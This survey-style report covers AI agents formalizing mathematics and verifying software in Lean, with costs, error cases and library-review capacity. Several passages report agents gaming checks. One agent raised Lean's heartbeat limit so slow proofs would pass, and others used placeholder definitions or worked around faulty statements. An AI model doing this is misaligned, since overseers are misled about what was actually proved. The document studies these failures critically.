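After Ilin announced the result, Mathlib maintainer Sébastien Gouëzel found a mistake in one line. The agent had used a symbol that it took to mean "smooth", but in Mathlib the symbol means "analytic", which is a stronger condition. The correction was easy and made the theorem more general, but the mistake had gone unnoticed through ten days of work, and other definitions could contain similar ones. Gouëzel also suggested proving that at least one plasma satisfies all 12 assumptions, since otherwise the theorem could be true but apply to nothing. Claude added that proof.

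*Formalization of Landau damping in the Vlasov--Poisson equations in Lean* (2026) reports on another plasma project. The project's agents struggled to reason directly in Lean, so the paper recommends having them work out each proof in ordinary language first, even when they hit a problem halfway through the formalization. The researchers considered a five-agent workflow over-engineered and describe a simpler one with a planner, a formalizer and an auditor.

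### An error in a physics paper

Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found that the main theorem of a widely cited 2006 physics paper is false. He did not use AI extensively and reports no working time, so the case is not evidence of a speedup.

The 2006 paper studies an extension of particle physics with a second set of Higgs fields. The model makes sense only if its energy has a lower limit. After some simplification, the energy is

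V = K · J₂(k) + K² · J₄(k)

where K is a positive number and k is a vector of length at most 1, which gives a direction. The paper claimed that the energy has a lower limit whenever J₄ is never negative and J₂ is not negative at any point where J₄ is zero.

In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only if k₁ = 1, and then k₂ has to be 0, so the example passes the test. But in directions very close to that point, with k₁ = cos t and k₂ = −sin t for a small angle t, the lowest energy is −1/(4 tan²(t/2)). This is about −100 for t = 0.1 and about −10,000 for t = 0.01, so no single lower limit holds for all directions, even though each direction has its own.

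Tooby-Smith had chosen the paper because he expected it to be correct and easy to formalize. The mistake affects only borderline cases, and he does not expect it to change many later results. Because this was one of the first physics papers anyone had tried to formalize, he suspects many others contain errors. Agents could make it practical to look for them.

### Proving that software works

Although a program is already written in a precise language, engineers still have to specify what it should do and prove that it does so. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

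*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a pipeline for verifying cryptographic code written in Rust. A tool translates the code into Lean. Engineers then write a specification or take one from a library, and engineers and AI provers prove that the code meets it.

The engineers' main example is a function that decides how far to shrink a problem in one round of a cryptographic protocol without exceeding several limits. They stated six theorems about it, and the prover Aleph proved two of them in February 2026. One of the two is that the result never exceeds the maximum the caller sets, and Aleph identified an unnecessary assumption in it. The other four theorems were still unproved in May.

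The provers were reliable on three kinds of task:

- following the branches of a program and treating each case separately;
- simple arithmetic bounds;
- routine simplification of the translated code.

Engineers handled the specifications and chose the axioms for outside code. They also had to find loop invariants (facts that stay true each time a loop repeats) and choose the right Mathlib lemmas for some algebraic identities. Klaus and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited to Aleph's two proofs and some informal experiments. They do not report how many hours the engineers worked.

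When the tools could not handle the production code, engineers also had to rewrite its mathematical core by hand in simpler Rust, and they verified that version. They consider the two versions equivalent, but the theorem applies directly only to the simpler one.

Some projects needed far less human help. In *Lean*, slides for a talk in March, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The Lean version passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved that compressing and then decompressing data with it returns the original, for any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). De Moura does not say how many hours people spent on this project either.

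The theorem is useful but covers only part of what people want from such software. A program that never made a file smaller could also satisfy it. No theorem covered the part that opens ZIP archives, and a 156-byte file that listed a false, enormous size for its contents could crash that part.

De Moura also had ten agents build Radix in one weekend. Radix is a small programming language with 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines. He wrote none of the code, but he told one stuck agent to read the documentation. In a smaller example, he wrote three lines that apply a function to every item in a tree. The AI wrote 70 lines containing a more efficient version and a proof that the two always agree. The simple program served as the specification, so he did not have to write a separate one.

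People still contributed more to harder projects. According to slides from Lean (2026), the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts, in 39,000 lines. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies needed human insight. De Moura reports that proving an important property of Amazon's Cedar software took 18 person-days, one of the few records of working time in this area, but he does not attribute any of that work to AI.

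Lean Squad, a GitHub project, goes furthest in removing people from the process. Its agents study existing software, decide what to specify and prove the theorems. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases, with "near-zero human involvement". The agents found real bugs in a drone autopilot, so at least some of the specifications were useful. The number of theorems does not show how much of the autopilot's important behaviour they cover, because the agents chose what to prove.

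### What provably safe AI would need

Some researchers propose building AI systems that come with a machine-checked proof that they will not cause certain kinds of harm. If the system only processes files, the proof can be about its code, as with zlib. If it controls a drone or a power station, the proof also needs a mathematical model of the equipment and its surroundings, and a definition of harm.

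Suppose engineers want to prove that a drone never comes within two metres of a person. They need equations for its flight, a maximum wind speed, limits on sensor errors and an assumption about how people move. An AI agent might prove the theorem overnight. But if a gust is stronger than the assumed maximum, the drone may hit someone even though the theorem is true.

Model use cost about $900 to $1,300 for an economics paper and $6,300 for the plasma theorem, which also took 50 hours of supervision. These figures give some idea of what the proof might cost. A proof for a drone could cost far more, partly because the drone's software solves differential equations approximately and the proof would need error bounds. The agents completed less than half of the statements in Butcher's textbook, which is on this subject.

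No comparable figure exists for choosing the model. The physics projects took their equations from existing theory, and the economics papers already contained their models of markets and voters. Lean could show that the 2006 test for the Higgs model was wrong, but it cannot show whether nature has a second set of Higgs fields or whether plasma in a reactor behaves like plasma in Ilin's periodic box. Answering such questions takes experiments and expert judgement, and none of these projects measured how long that takes or whether AI makes it faster.

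Faster proofs could still help engineers choose a model. If a new proof takes a night instead of a year, they can change the maximum wind speed and check whether the guarantee holds. They still need measurements of real wind to choose the maximum.

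## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

Even when everyone agrees on the mathematics, a Lean statement can differ in meaning from the textbook or paper it formalizes. The kernel cannot detect this because it never receives the original text, so someone has to read both and decide whether they mean the same thing.

This reading matters more now because language models often write statements that compile but mean something else. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an agent running GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level statements. About 87 per cent of the translations compiled, but only 58 per cent were faithful, so roughly a third of those that compiled had the wrong meaning.

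The checking software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a mismatch between Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions that allowed a very short bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers patched the mismatch within five days of the report in September 2026. The kernel was not at fault, but Lean's documentation describes a separate bug that was in the kernel. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share that bug, so running several checkers makes it less likely that a false proof gets through.

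### How a translation can compile and still be wrong

A missing assumption often makes a statement false. In ordinary arithmetic, n − m + m = n for any two whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 0 − 1 is 0, and 0 − 1 + 1 is 1 instead of 0. The formal statement needs the assumption that m is at most n. If the translator leaves it out, nobody can prove the theorem, and a search for counterexamples will quickly find one. A missing assumption inside a definition is harder to notice because many theorems about the definition may still be true.

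Assumptions that contradict one another, such as n < 3 and n > 5, make a statement vacuously true. Che and colleagues test for this by replacing the conclusion with "false" and trying to prove the new statement. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory.

A formal statement can be easy to prove because its conclusion is weaker than the original. Suppose a book says that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, and the translator forgets the word "prime". Every number divides itself, so the formal theorem is true and has a one-line proof.

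The fault can also be in a definition, as in this invented example:

```
def sortList (l : List Nat) : List Nat := l

theorem same_length (l : List Nat) :
    (sortList l).length = l.length := rfl
```

The theorem is that sorting a list does not change its length. It is correct and Lean accepts it, but `sortList` returns the list unsorted. Gloeckle and colleagues found that agents early in Meta's textbook run used the same kind of placeholder, replacing a complicated map with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

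### Two wrong definitions that agents built on

The hardest part of Meta's combinatorics textbook was a construction called the Bender–Knuth involution. It acts on tableaux, which are arrangements of whole numbers that never decrease along a row and always increase down a column. For the numbers 1 and 2, it swaps the number of 1s with the number of 2s without breaking these rules. For example, the single row 1 2 2 2 becomes 1 1 1 2. The row has two more 2s than 1s, so the leftmost two 2s change. In larger tableaux, the entries above and below limit which numbers can change, and the textbook takes five pages to define the involution, with worked examples and drawings.

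The agents wrote two definitions for different parts of the book, and both were wrong. One changed the rightmost surplus entries instead of the leftmost, which would turn 1 2 2 2 into 1 2 1 1 and put the row out of order. The other omitted the matching rules and changed every eligible entry.

Both definitions compiled, and agents proved whatever lemmas held under them. When a lemma was false, agents left comments and even counterexamples but did not work out how to repair the underlying definition. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect their own instructions made this worse, because they told provers to concentrate on making progress and the reviewing agents insisted on protecting existing code.

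A similar failure needed a human expert. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, had agents formalize a textbook that defines its own systems of proof. One of its rules lets a logician prove a statement about every x by proving it for an arbitrary y. For y to be arbitrary, nothing else in the argument may mention it. Without this condition, the rule is unsound. It would let a logician infer "if y is even, then every number is even" from "if y is even, then y is even", which is always true.

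The condition appears at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the incomplete definition because users can define any set of rules, sound or not. Later, an agent kept failing to prove a theorem that depended on the rule and could not tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong. An expert can trace such a failure through the dependencies to the missing condition.

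Feng and colleagues found that agents often worked around a faulty statement instead of correcting it, so more and more code depended on the fault. The experts then had to discard all that code. Over the whole project, they spent about six person-months, dealt with more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30 per cent of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and the paper beside it

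Even when the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the formal proof may differ from the written one. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite with the Lean proof released alongside it. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but some of its intermediate estimates differ from those in the written proof.

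Their clearest example is a lemma about a function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined. An operator N differentiates F in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes this. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions of the lemma are:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that do not depend on F. To control m derivatives of the answer, the paper's estimate requires four extra derivatives of F and the Lean version requires five, so the Lean estimate is weaker.

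The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. If r derivatives of F are bounded, the size of each wave is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻ʳ. Applying N⁻¹ can multiply this by 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by (1 + |k|)ᵐ. The exponents add up to −(m + 4) + 1 + m = −3 when r = m + 4, and to −4 when r = m + 5. In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite for any exponent below −2, so both arguments work, and the Lean proof requires one more derivative than necessary. The weaker estimate still applies to F, which has derivatives of every order.

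The second example is a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound uses only a measure of the fluid's velocity, but the Lean bound also involves how quickly the velocity changes from place to place. Neither bound follows easily from the other. The paper's proof cites a theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof needs only a more elementary fact about that operator.

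Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the first, the theorem already has a faithful formal statement and any valid Lean proof counts as success, so success does not show that the written proof is correct. In the second, the system has to translate the written text, including its definitions, lemmas and arguments.

In one example, a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra received a wrong proof that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, but p(0) is 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original proof was right.

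Bastounis and colleagues accept that a theorem can have two valid proofs, and they give an example in which a correct written proof about matrices becomes a different but equally correct Lean proof. They make no claim about whether OpenAI's paper is correct, so their result gives no reason to doubt the theorem. But the result does mean that the paper still needs ordinary refereeing, and that the 17 hours OpenAI spent on formalization and verification are not the time needed to check all 166 pages.

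Researchers have begun to measure how closely a formal proof follows a written one. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) uses people and AI judges to assess Lean versions of the proofs in Euclid's *Elements*. The AI judges give separate scores for the objects, steps, structure, cited results and assumptions. In *Unit*, Coquand (2026) describes a checker that reports which definitions it had to expand at each step, so a reader can compare them with those the text uses there. He acknowledges that a good match cannot rule out a different argument or a mistranslated statement.

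### What the impossibility argument means in practice

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that when a text takes for granted that something exists, translating it faithfully is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop.

Suppose a book takes a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists, so a translator that is always correct must determine whether it does. No program can do this for every such polynomial with nine or more unknowns x₁, …, xₖ, even with the help of a device that solves the halting problem. More complicated definitions of the same kind make the question harder,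 without limit.

A translator can easily get such a case wrong without noticing. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, there is a solution for every n (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0), so the number the book defines does not exist. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets n = 0 and r = 1, and the algebra compiles.

The theorem rules out a program that, for every possible text, either translates it faithfully or correctly reports that it cannot be translated. It does not establish how often translators fail on the texts that mathematicians write. It also does not rule out a program that can answer "I don't know" and pass the question to a person, or one that requires a proof that n exists before using it, as Shum did with the mean and variance in his probability textbook.

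The practical failures described here were much easier to detect than the theorem might suggest, because comparing m + 4 with m + 5, or noticing a missing condition on y, does not require solving an undecidable problem. The chatbot found each Navier–Stokes mismatch in just over three minutes, although Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma or estimate to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation. They describe checking the examples by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

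### Errors in benchmark translations

People who write formal statements for benchmarks also make mistakes. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40 per cent of the formal statements in miniF2F, a benchmark used for years to test provers. In most problems, the formal version simplified the problem and made it easier than intended. A prover could therefore get credit without solving the original problem.

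Dai, Yan and Lin (2026, *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*) found two faulty reference translations while testing models on 186 undergraduate problems. One problem asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is never a whole number. The reference version adds the same fraction, 1/(n + 2), n times. For n = 3 it gives 3/5 instead of 5/6. The faulty sum is also never a whole number for positive n, so a prover could succeed without anyone noticing the mistake. The other reference includes the condition that p divides 0, which is always true and makes half of the theorem trivial.

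The same experiment shows why Lean's error messages are not enough to ensure that a translation is correct. On its first attempt, the model DeepSeek V4-Pro produced 111 translations that compiled, and an AI judge considered 16 of them wrong. After the model revised its work using Lean's messages, 141 compiled and the judge considered 10 wrong. Eight of those ten were new. In the other two cases, the judge compared the model's answers with the faulty references.

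Formal statements of open problems contain similar errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) mentions a formal version of an Erdős problem that required m to be nonzero when it should have required this of n. AI systems helped find this and other mistakes in the collection that included the problem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors to another collection, FormalConjectures, had merged 511 corrections for its 3,604 statements by October 2026.

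### How long the reading takes

None of these projects reports how long it takes to check one statement, so the times below are illustrative. They are based on an assumed 15 minutes for a mathematician who knows Lean to compare a formal statement or definition with its source.

| What someone reads | Items | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| One lemma in the logic textbook and the 79 declarations it depends on | 80 | 20 hours |
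| The target statements in Meta's combinatorics textbook | 340 | 85 hours |
| Every declaration in the logic textbook | 4,076 | 1,019 hours |
| Every declaration in Meta's combinatorics textbook | 5,900 | 1,475 hours |

Meta's agents finished their run in a week. One person working 40 hours a week would need just over two weeks to read the 340 targets and about 37 weeks to read everything.

A full check would take more than 85 hours, because a target can be wrong even if its text looks right. For example, a theorem about the Bender–Knuth involution means something different if the definition of the involution is wrong. But a full check would probably take less than 1,475 hours, because most helper lemmas appear only inside proofs, where the kernel's check is enough. A reviewer needs to read only the targets and every definition that affects their meaning. The 20 hours for a single lemma are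 a poor basis for estimating the time a whole book would take, because later lemmas use many of the same definitions.

The logic textbook provides one real figure to compare with these. Experts spent six person-months on it, which at 170 hours a month is 1,020 hours, or almost exactly 15 minutes for each of its 4,076 declarations. The match is a coincidence, since the experts spent part of that time rewriting code and may not have read every declaration. Still, the figure suggests that checking and repairing a textbook's formalization can take hundreds of hours even when agents write most of the code.

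At the same assumed rate, the 855 items that nobody has yet reviewed in the economics library EconCSLib would take about 214 hours.

### What reduces the reading

Stating a theorem entirely in Mathlib's terms reduces the checking most, because other people have already reviewed the definitions. A reader then has to check only the theorem's statement, however long the proof is. The Riemann hypothesis proof, for example, depends directly only on Mathlib. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified both its statement and its proof. They used several checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

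Mathlib lacks definitions that most research needs. Browning and colleagues read 207 papers published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and judged that Mathlib's existing definitions could directly express the main theorems of only 40 (19 per cent). The rest need new definitions, which someone other than their writer has to check.

AI can also look for results that Mathlib already contains. In a test reported in *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026), a language model compared passages from the Stacks Project with statements in Mathlib and labelled 228 of 1,810 candidates as exact matches. Accepting all of these without review would leave reviewers with 13 per cent fewer candidates to read. The "exact" labels seem reliable. In an earlier test, 16 of them disagreed with the human annotations, and a manual review found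 that the model was right in 14 of those cases. People still needed to review the pairs it labelled as equivalent, or as one statement generalizing the other.

After a first review, software can save people from reading the same statements again. A theorem's meaning can change even if its text doesn't, because someone has edited a definition it uses. Che and colleagues built a tool that records how Lean interpreted each reviewed statement and its definitions. It flags a statement for a new review if this record no longer matches, or if someone edits the ordinary-language version. It sends every decision on a file back for review if the version of Lean or Mathlib changes, or if another project file that the reviewed file imports changes. Over 229 pairs of consecutive Mathlib revisions, it sent back 118 of 12,898 simulated review decisions, or less than 1 per cent. Every method that compared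 only text either missed at least 38 of those 118 or sent back at least 13 times as many decisions.

The tool also helps with a first review by removing assumptions, searching for counterexamples and testing for contradictions. On 1,527 statements that people had already labelled, 88 to 96 per cent of those it flagged as unfaithful were unfaithful. Reviewers can therefore start with the flagged statements, but they still have to read the rest.

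AI reviewers can catch mistakes that experts miss. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing formal statements by hand for the main results of 50 *Annals* papers. After mathematicians had reviewed them all, the team had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. They also found that the published theorems in another seven papers lacked necessary assumptions, mostly trivial ones. One theorem, for example, bounds a positive number by a multiple of a logarithm, but the paper does not exclude a case in which the logarithm is zero.

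People reviewed all the findings before changing anything, so the audit added to their work without replacing any of it, but it made the result more reliable. The 50 statements went public on 17 August 2026. By early October, provers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of them, and nobody had found another mistranslation. People are likely to notice a mistranslated statement when it turns out to be false or suspiciously easy to prove.

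Other groups use one AI model to translate the Lean back into ordinary language without seeing the original, and another to compare the translation with the original. Meek and colleagues used both this method and direct comparison in their audit of the numerical methods textbook. The translation can help reviewers who do not read Lean, but it may be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests its AI judge against blinded human reviewers, on both statements the judge accepted and ones it rejected. Both groups matter because wrong rejections waste reviewers' time and wrong acceptances let errors through.

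Meta's later run on 26 textbooks shows the risk of relying on AI reviewers alone. Other agents did most of the checking that the formal statements matched the books, and the researchers counted 71 per cent of the targets as complete. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who disputed the results. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta reported 56 per cent of the statements formalized and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent wrote that the results the system had proved in an algebraic geometry book appeared to be exactly those already in Mathlib. These are forum comments about particular books, and the mathematicians who reviewed the formalization of Richard Stanley's combinatorics notes found most of it solid. Still, it is safer to treat 71 per cent as an upper limit on what the system formalized faithfully.

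Side-by-side displays make the remaining reading easier. Gloeckle and colleagues published a website that shows the combinatorics textbook next to its Lean version, so a reader can go straight to the 340 targets, about 6 per cent of the 5,900 declarations. Garg built a similar dashboard for EconCSLib. Neither project measured how much time its display saves.

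## Turning a checked proof into reusable library code

A faithful statement with a complete proof is enough to show that a theorem is true. Building on the theorem also requires the definitions and lemmas used to prove it, which may suit only that proof. In one well-documented case, agents completed a proof in nine days. An expert and the agents then spent most of another month working on the code, which still fell short of library standard.

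### What a library needs beyond a valid proof

General definitions save the most work later. Suppose a project defines polynomials with whole-number coefficients and proves fifty lemmas about them. A later project that uses real coefficients has to write a more general definition, prove that the old one is a special case, and convert the lemmas it needs, which can be harder than starting again.

A good library interface lets people use a mathematical object without knowing how it was constructed. Mathlib, for example, constructs the real numbers from sequences of fractions, but few users need to know this because the library has lemmas about adding, comparing and taking limits of real numbers.

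Duplicates cause trouble because a lemma about one version of a definition does not automatically apply to the other. Even an extra name for something simple can get in the way, as in this invented example:

```
def IsShort (n : Nat) : Prop := n < 10
```

Lean's simplifier, `simp`, has many lemmas about `<`, but it matches them against expressions as written. It will not apply them to `IsShort n`, which is defined using `<`, unless someone tells it to unfold the definition.

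The code also has to compile quickly, and someone has to maintain it because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. Baanen and colleagues describe how Mathlib's maintainers phase out old names, use automatic checks called linters to catch common mistakes, and redesign parts of the library that have become slow.

### Nine days for the proof and 27 more for the code

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had agents formalize a theorem of Alexander Grothendieck and then had an expert review the result as library code. The theorem concerns sheaf cohomology, which assigns a numbered sequence of groups to a space. These groups measure what can go wrong when combining local information into global information. Grothendieck proved that, for a large class of spaces used in algebraic geometry, every group numbered above the dimension of the space is zero.

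Ilin and Nugent wrote the formal statement themselves, using only Mathlib's definitions, so the agent could not make the theorem easier by redefining its terms. They gave Claude Code the proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook to follow, with Aristotle available for individual lemmas.

| Phase in 2026 | Dates | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| Agents complete the proof | 27 March–4 April | 9 |
| Break | 5–7 April | 3 |
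| Expert reviews the code | 8–15 April | 8 |
| Break | 16 April | 1 |
| Agents revise and shorten the code | 17 April–1 May | 15 |

The project lasted 36 days, and 27 of them (75 per cent) came after the proof was complete. Excluding the two breaks, 23 of 32 days (72 per cent) did. Even if the agents had produced the proof instantly, the project would still have taken 27 days, making it only 1.3 times as fast.

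The 27 days are calendar time, so they do not measure how long the expert spent reading each day, and the agents did most of the revision. The figure also understates the time needed to produce library code, because the result was not up to Mathlib's standard on 1 May.

The recorded use of Claude over the whole project would have cost about $13,000 at list prices, including about $10,000 for rereading stored text. Ilin and Nugent used a $200 subscription instead. The estimate excludes OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which helped with the revision.

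### One good definition out of 62

The first version had about 5,000 lines and followed the overall argument the expert had expected. Ilin and Nugent call it remarkable that an agent could produce such a sophisticated proof from a statement and a textbook, and say this was not possible a year earlier.

The definitions were much worse. The agent wrote 62, and the expert considered only one well made. It describes how a closed subset sits inside a larger space. Mathlib already had the same construction for open subsets, and the agent probably copied the interface from there. Among the other 61:

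- One was simply another way to write that a number is less than the dimension of the space.
- One saved a single character of typing.
- Two were essentially the same definition under different names.
- One repeated a Mathlib definition under a long name that mentioned three unrelated concepts.
- One applied only to sheaves of abelian groups on topological spaces, although the idea is much more general.

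The agents used the expert's comments as a checklist and improved some parts of the code much more than others. They renamed and reorganized the files, wrote readable documentation and made every specific change to a theorem that the expert had requested. For example, several theorems covered only a special kind of exact sequence, although they were true for all short exact sequences. Elsewhere the agents had proved only "if x = 0 then y = 0", which was all they needed, although x = y was also true. They replaced the weaker results with the stronger ones, even when this meant rewriting a lot of code.

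But when the expert asked the agents to look for similar improvements themselves, they found almost none. The definitions did not noticeably improve either. The expert had also asked for an interface for cohomology. The agents' file of almost 800 lines made later proofs cleaner, but most of its lemmas suited only the proof that had first needed them. The agents did better with the dimension of a space, a much simpler concept.

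Ilin and Nugent attribute the successful requests to a clear test for completion, such as whether an old name had disappeared. There is no such test for whether a definition is good, because its value depends on theorems nobody has proved yet.

An agent can also pass a test in the wrong way. Lean limits the computation allowed for each proof, measured in heartbeats, and the agent got past slow proofs by raising the limit from 200,000 to as much as 12.8 million. When one of the researchers insisted on the default limit, the number of sorries (placeholders for missing proofs) rose from 3 to 24. The agent then removed them by splitting long proofs into named lemmas, which also made the code easier to read.

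This result comes from one theorem, and the expert was one of the two researchers. Agents may do better when people design the library first, as Axiom Math's team did with PrimeGapsLib. Still, the result is consistent with complaints about Gauss's prime number theorem code, which also had a complete proof but a poor interface.

### How agents' edits differ from people's

The agents in that project had instructions about what to work on. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, examined what agents do when they can choose. They used nine public Lean projects, including Buzzard's Fermat project and the sphere-packing project, with more than 6,000 commits (saved changes) in total. For each human commit that changed Lean code, except those that only merged separate lines of work, they gave an agent the project as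 it stood just before the commit and asked it to "take the next step". They then compared the agent's edit with the human's.

They tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Codex with GPT-5.2. "Items" in this table include theorems and lemmas as well as definitions:

| Measure | People | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items added | 10,618 | 4,640 | 1,974 | 2,056 |
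| Items modified | 6,975 | 6,178 | 4,876 | 1,394 |
| Items removed | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |
| Median characters changed per modification | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
| Modified items that contained a sorry | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Edits unconnected to any other in the same commit | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |

People removed 8 to 86 times as many items as the agents did. Gyevnár and DeDeo count renaming an item as removing it and adding another, so part of the difference comes from people reorganizing their code. A library still needs this reorganizing, and the agents rarely did it without being asked.

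The agents mostly looked for a sorry and filled it with a large block of proof. This can save people tedious work, but the author may have left the sorry there because they expect to change the statement, know that it is false, or are waiting for a result from another project. Depending on the agent, 25 to 48 per cent of the items whose sorry it chose to work on later got a new statement, and some of those proofs would have needed repair or replacement.

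The agents also tended to work near a project's most basic definitions or its final theorems. People worked more on the lemmas in between, where the choice of intermediate steps determines how the argument is organized. The agents also tended to pick proofs written in an unusual way and rewrite them in a more conventional style, while people's edits left the average level of unusualness almost unchanged.

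For a shared project, this suggests letting agents fill gaps while people decide how the argument fits together. It would help if authors noted beside each `sorry` whether it was ready to prove. Gyevnár and DeDeo also worry that mathematicians will start writing shorter, more predictable and less connected definitions to get more help from agents.

The prompt probably explains part of the difference, because the agents were asked to make progress on the project and filling a `sorry` is the most obvious way to do that. Agents can remove duplicates when that is their job, as the maintainer agents in Meta's textbook run did. The models may also have seen the later history of these projects in training, which would probably make their edits look more like human edits.

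### How much Mathlib can review

Anyone can comment on a proposed change to Mathlib, and experienced reviewers can recommend it, but only a maintainer can accept it. *Scaling mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) reports 28 maintainers in January 2025, and a June 2026 copy of the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* also lists 28. The 60 reviewers share some of the work, and they had first recommended about a third of the 4,986 accepted changes that Rothgang counted.

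The number of open proposals to Mathlib almost doubled in a year, from 1,065 on 16 September 2024 (Mathlib review dashboard, 2024) to just under 2,000 in September 2025 (Lean community, *How to contribute to mathlib*). Many of these are drafts or need changes from their authors. The queue for review is much shorter, at about 300 proposals, with a median wait of around two weeks, according to the Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*.

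The Initiative pays staff to support Mathlib, and five of Mathlib's 28 maintainers now work for it. It planned to hire mathematicians as editors and answer 90 per cent of review rounds within a week by September 2026. There seems to be no published figure showing whether it met the target.

AI tools probably account for some of the increase in proposals, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The blogger thequantummilkman reports in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* that maintainers are getting more spam, but the blogger could not find statistics tracking it over time.

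Mathlib allows AI-written code if contributors name the tools they used, explain how they used them, and understand and vouch for everything they submit. According to its rules, as of March 2026, AI-written code falls short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". Mathlib discourages people who do not want to learn Lean from submitting AI-written code, because reviewing such code takes maintainers more effort than it is worth.

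The rule on disclosing AI use grew out of a policy proposal by Rothgang (2025). He wanted to know when contributors had used AI because people and AI make different mistakes, so he would review their code differently. Another contributor warned that if reviewers treated AI-assisted work less favourably, people would have a reason to hide their use of AI.

AI could help most by doing some of the reviewing, but the agents tested in spring 2026 were poor at it. Xie and colleagues collected 15,895 versions of proposed changes, all of which compiled. Mathlib accepted some of these versions, and contributors later revised or abandoned the rest. Codex with GPT-5.4 judged 500 accepted versions and 500 of the others. It could read the surrounding code but not the reviewers' comments. It classified 92 per cent of the accepted versions correctly but only 12 per cent of the others, for an average of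 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models may do better, and some of the revisions may have been minor.

Mathlib's growth still looks linear in 2026, as Rammal's slides showed. In *mathlib growth*, Commelin (2021) noticed that the number of lines added each month was stable even though the number of contributors was rising. He suggested that for every new contributor, an old one stopped contributing.

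AI writes code much faster than this. Lean FRO mentions one AI-assisted disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, submitted in July 2026, that has 1.2 million lines. At Mathlib's earlier pace of about 37,000 lines a month, adding that much code would take 2.7 years, and adding the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof would take 29 years. Cleaning up either proof would make it much shorter, but someone would have to do that work before adding it to Mathlib.

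### The case for ugly proofs

In *sloplib* (February 2026), Buzzard asked other Lean users what would go wrong if AI maintained its own copy of Mathlib and kept adding badly written proofs. He expected proofs ten times longer than an expert's, unnecessary definitions and code that was hard to maintain. But the library might also contain complete proofs of theorems he needed for his Fermat project, where progress was slow. AI could not work on open problems in the Langlands program, a large area of modern number theory, because nobody could yet state them in Lean. A badly written library might allow people to state them in Lean sooner. Buzzard was not proposing to build such a library, but he had no coherent argument against it.

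In reply, Anne Baanen pointed out that such a library would soon need many powerful machines to compile it. Joseph Myers suspected that the excess length would multiply. If each proof is ten times too long and uses ten times too many lemmas that are themselves too long, the total grows by a factor of 10ⁿ for a proof with n levels.

The Fermat run is the best evidence against the strongest form of this objection. The agents built many layers of theory on their own untidy code and still finished in 11 days. Their proof was at least 16 times as long per source page as Meta's textbook formalization, but Myers's formula would give a factor of 100 after only two levels. The agents could also search their own code, as they did for the Langlands–Tunnell theorem.

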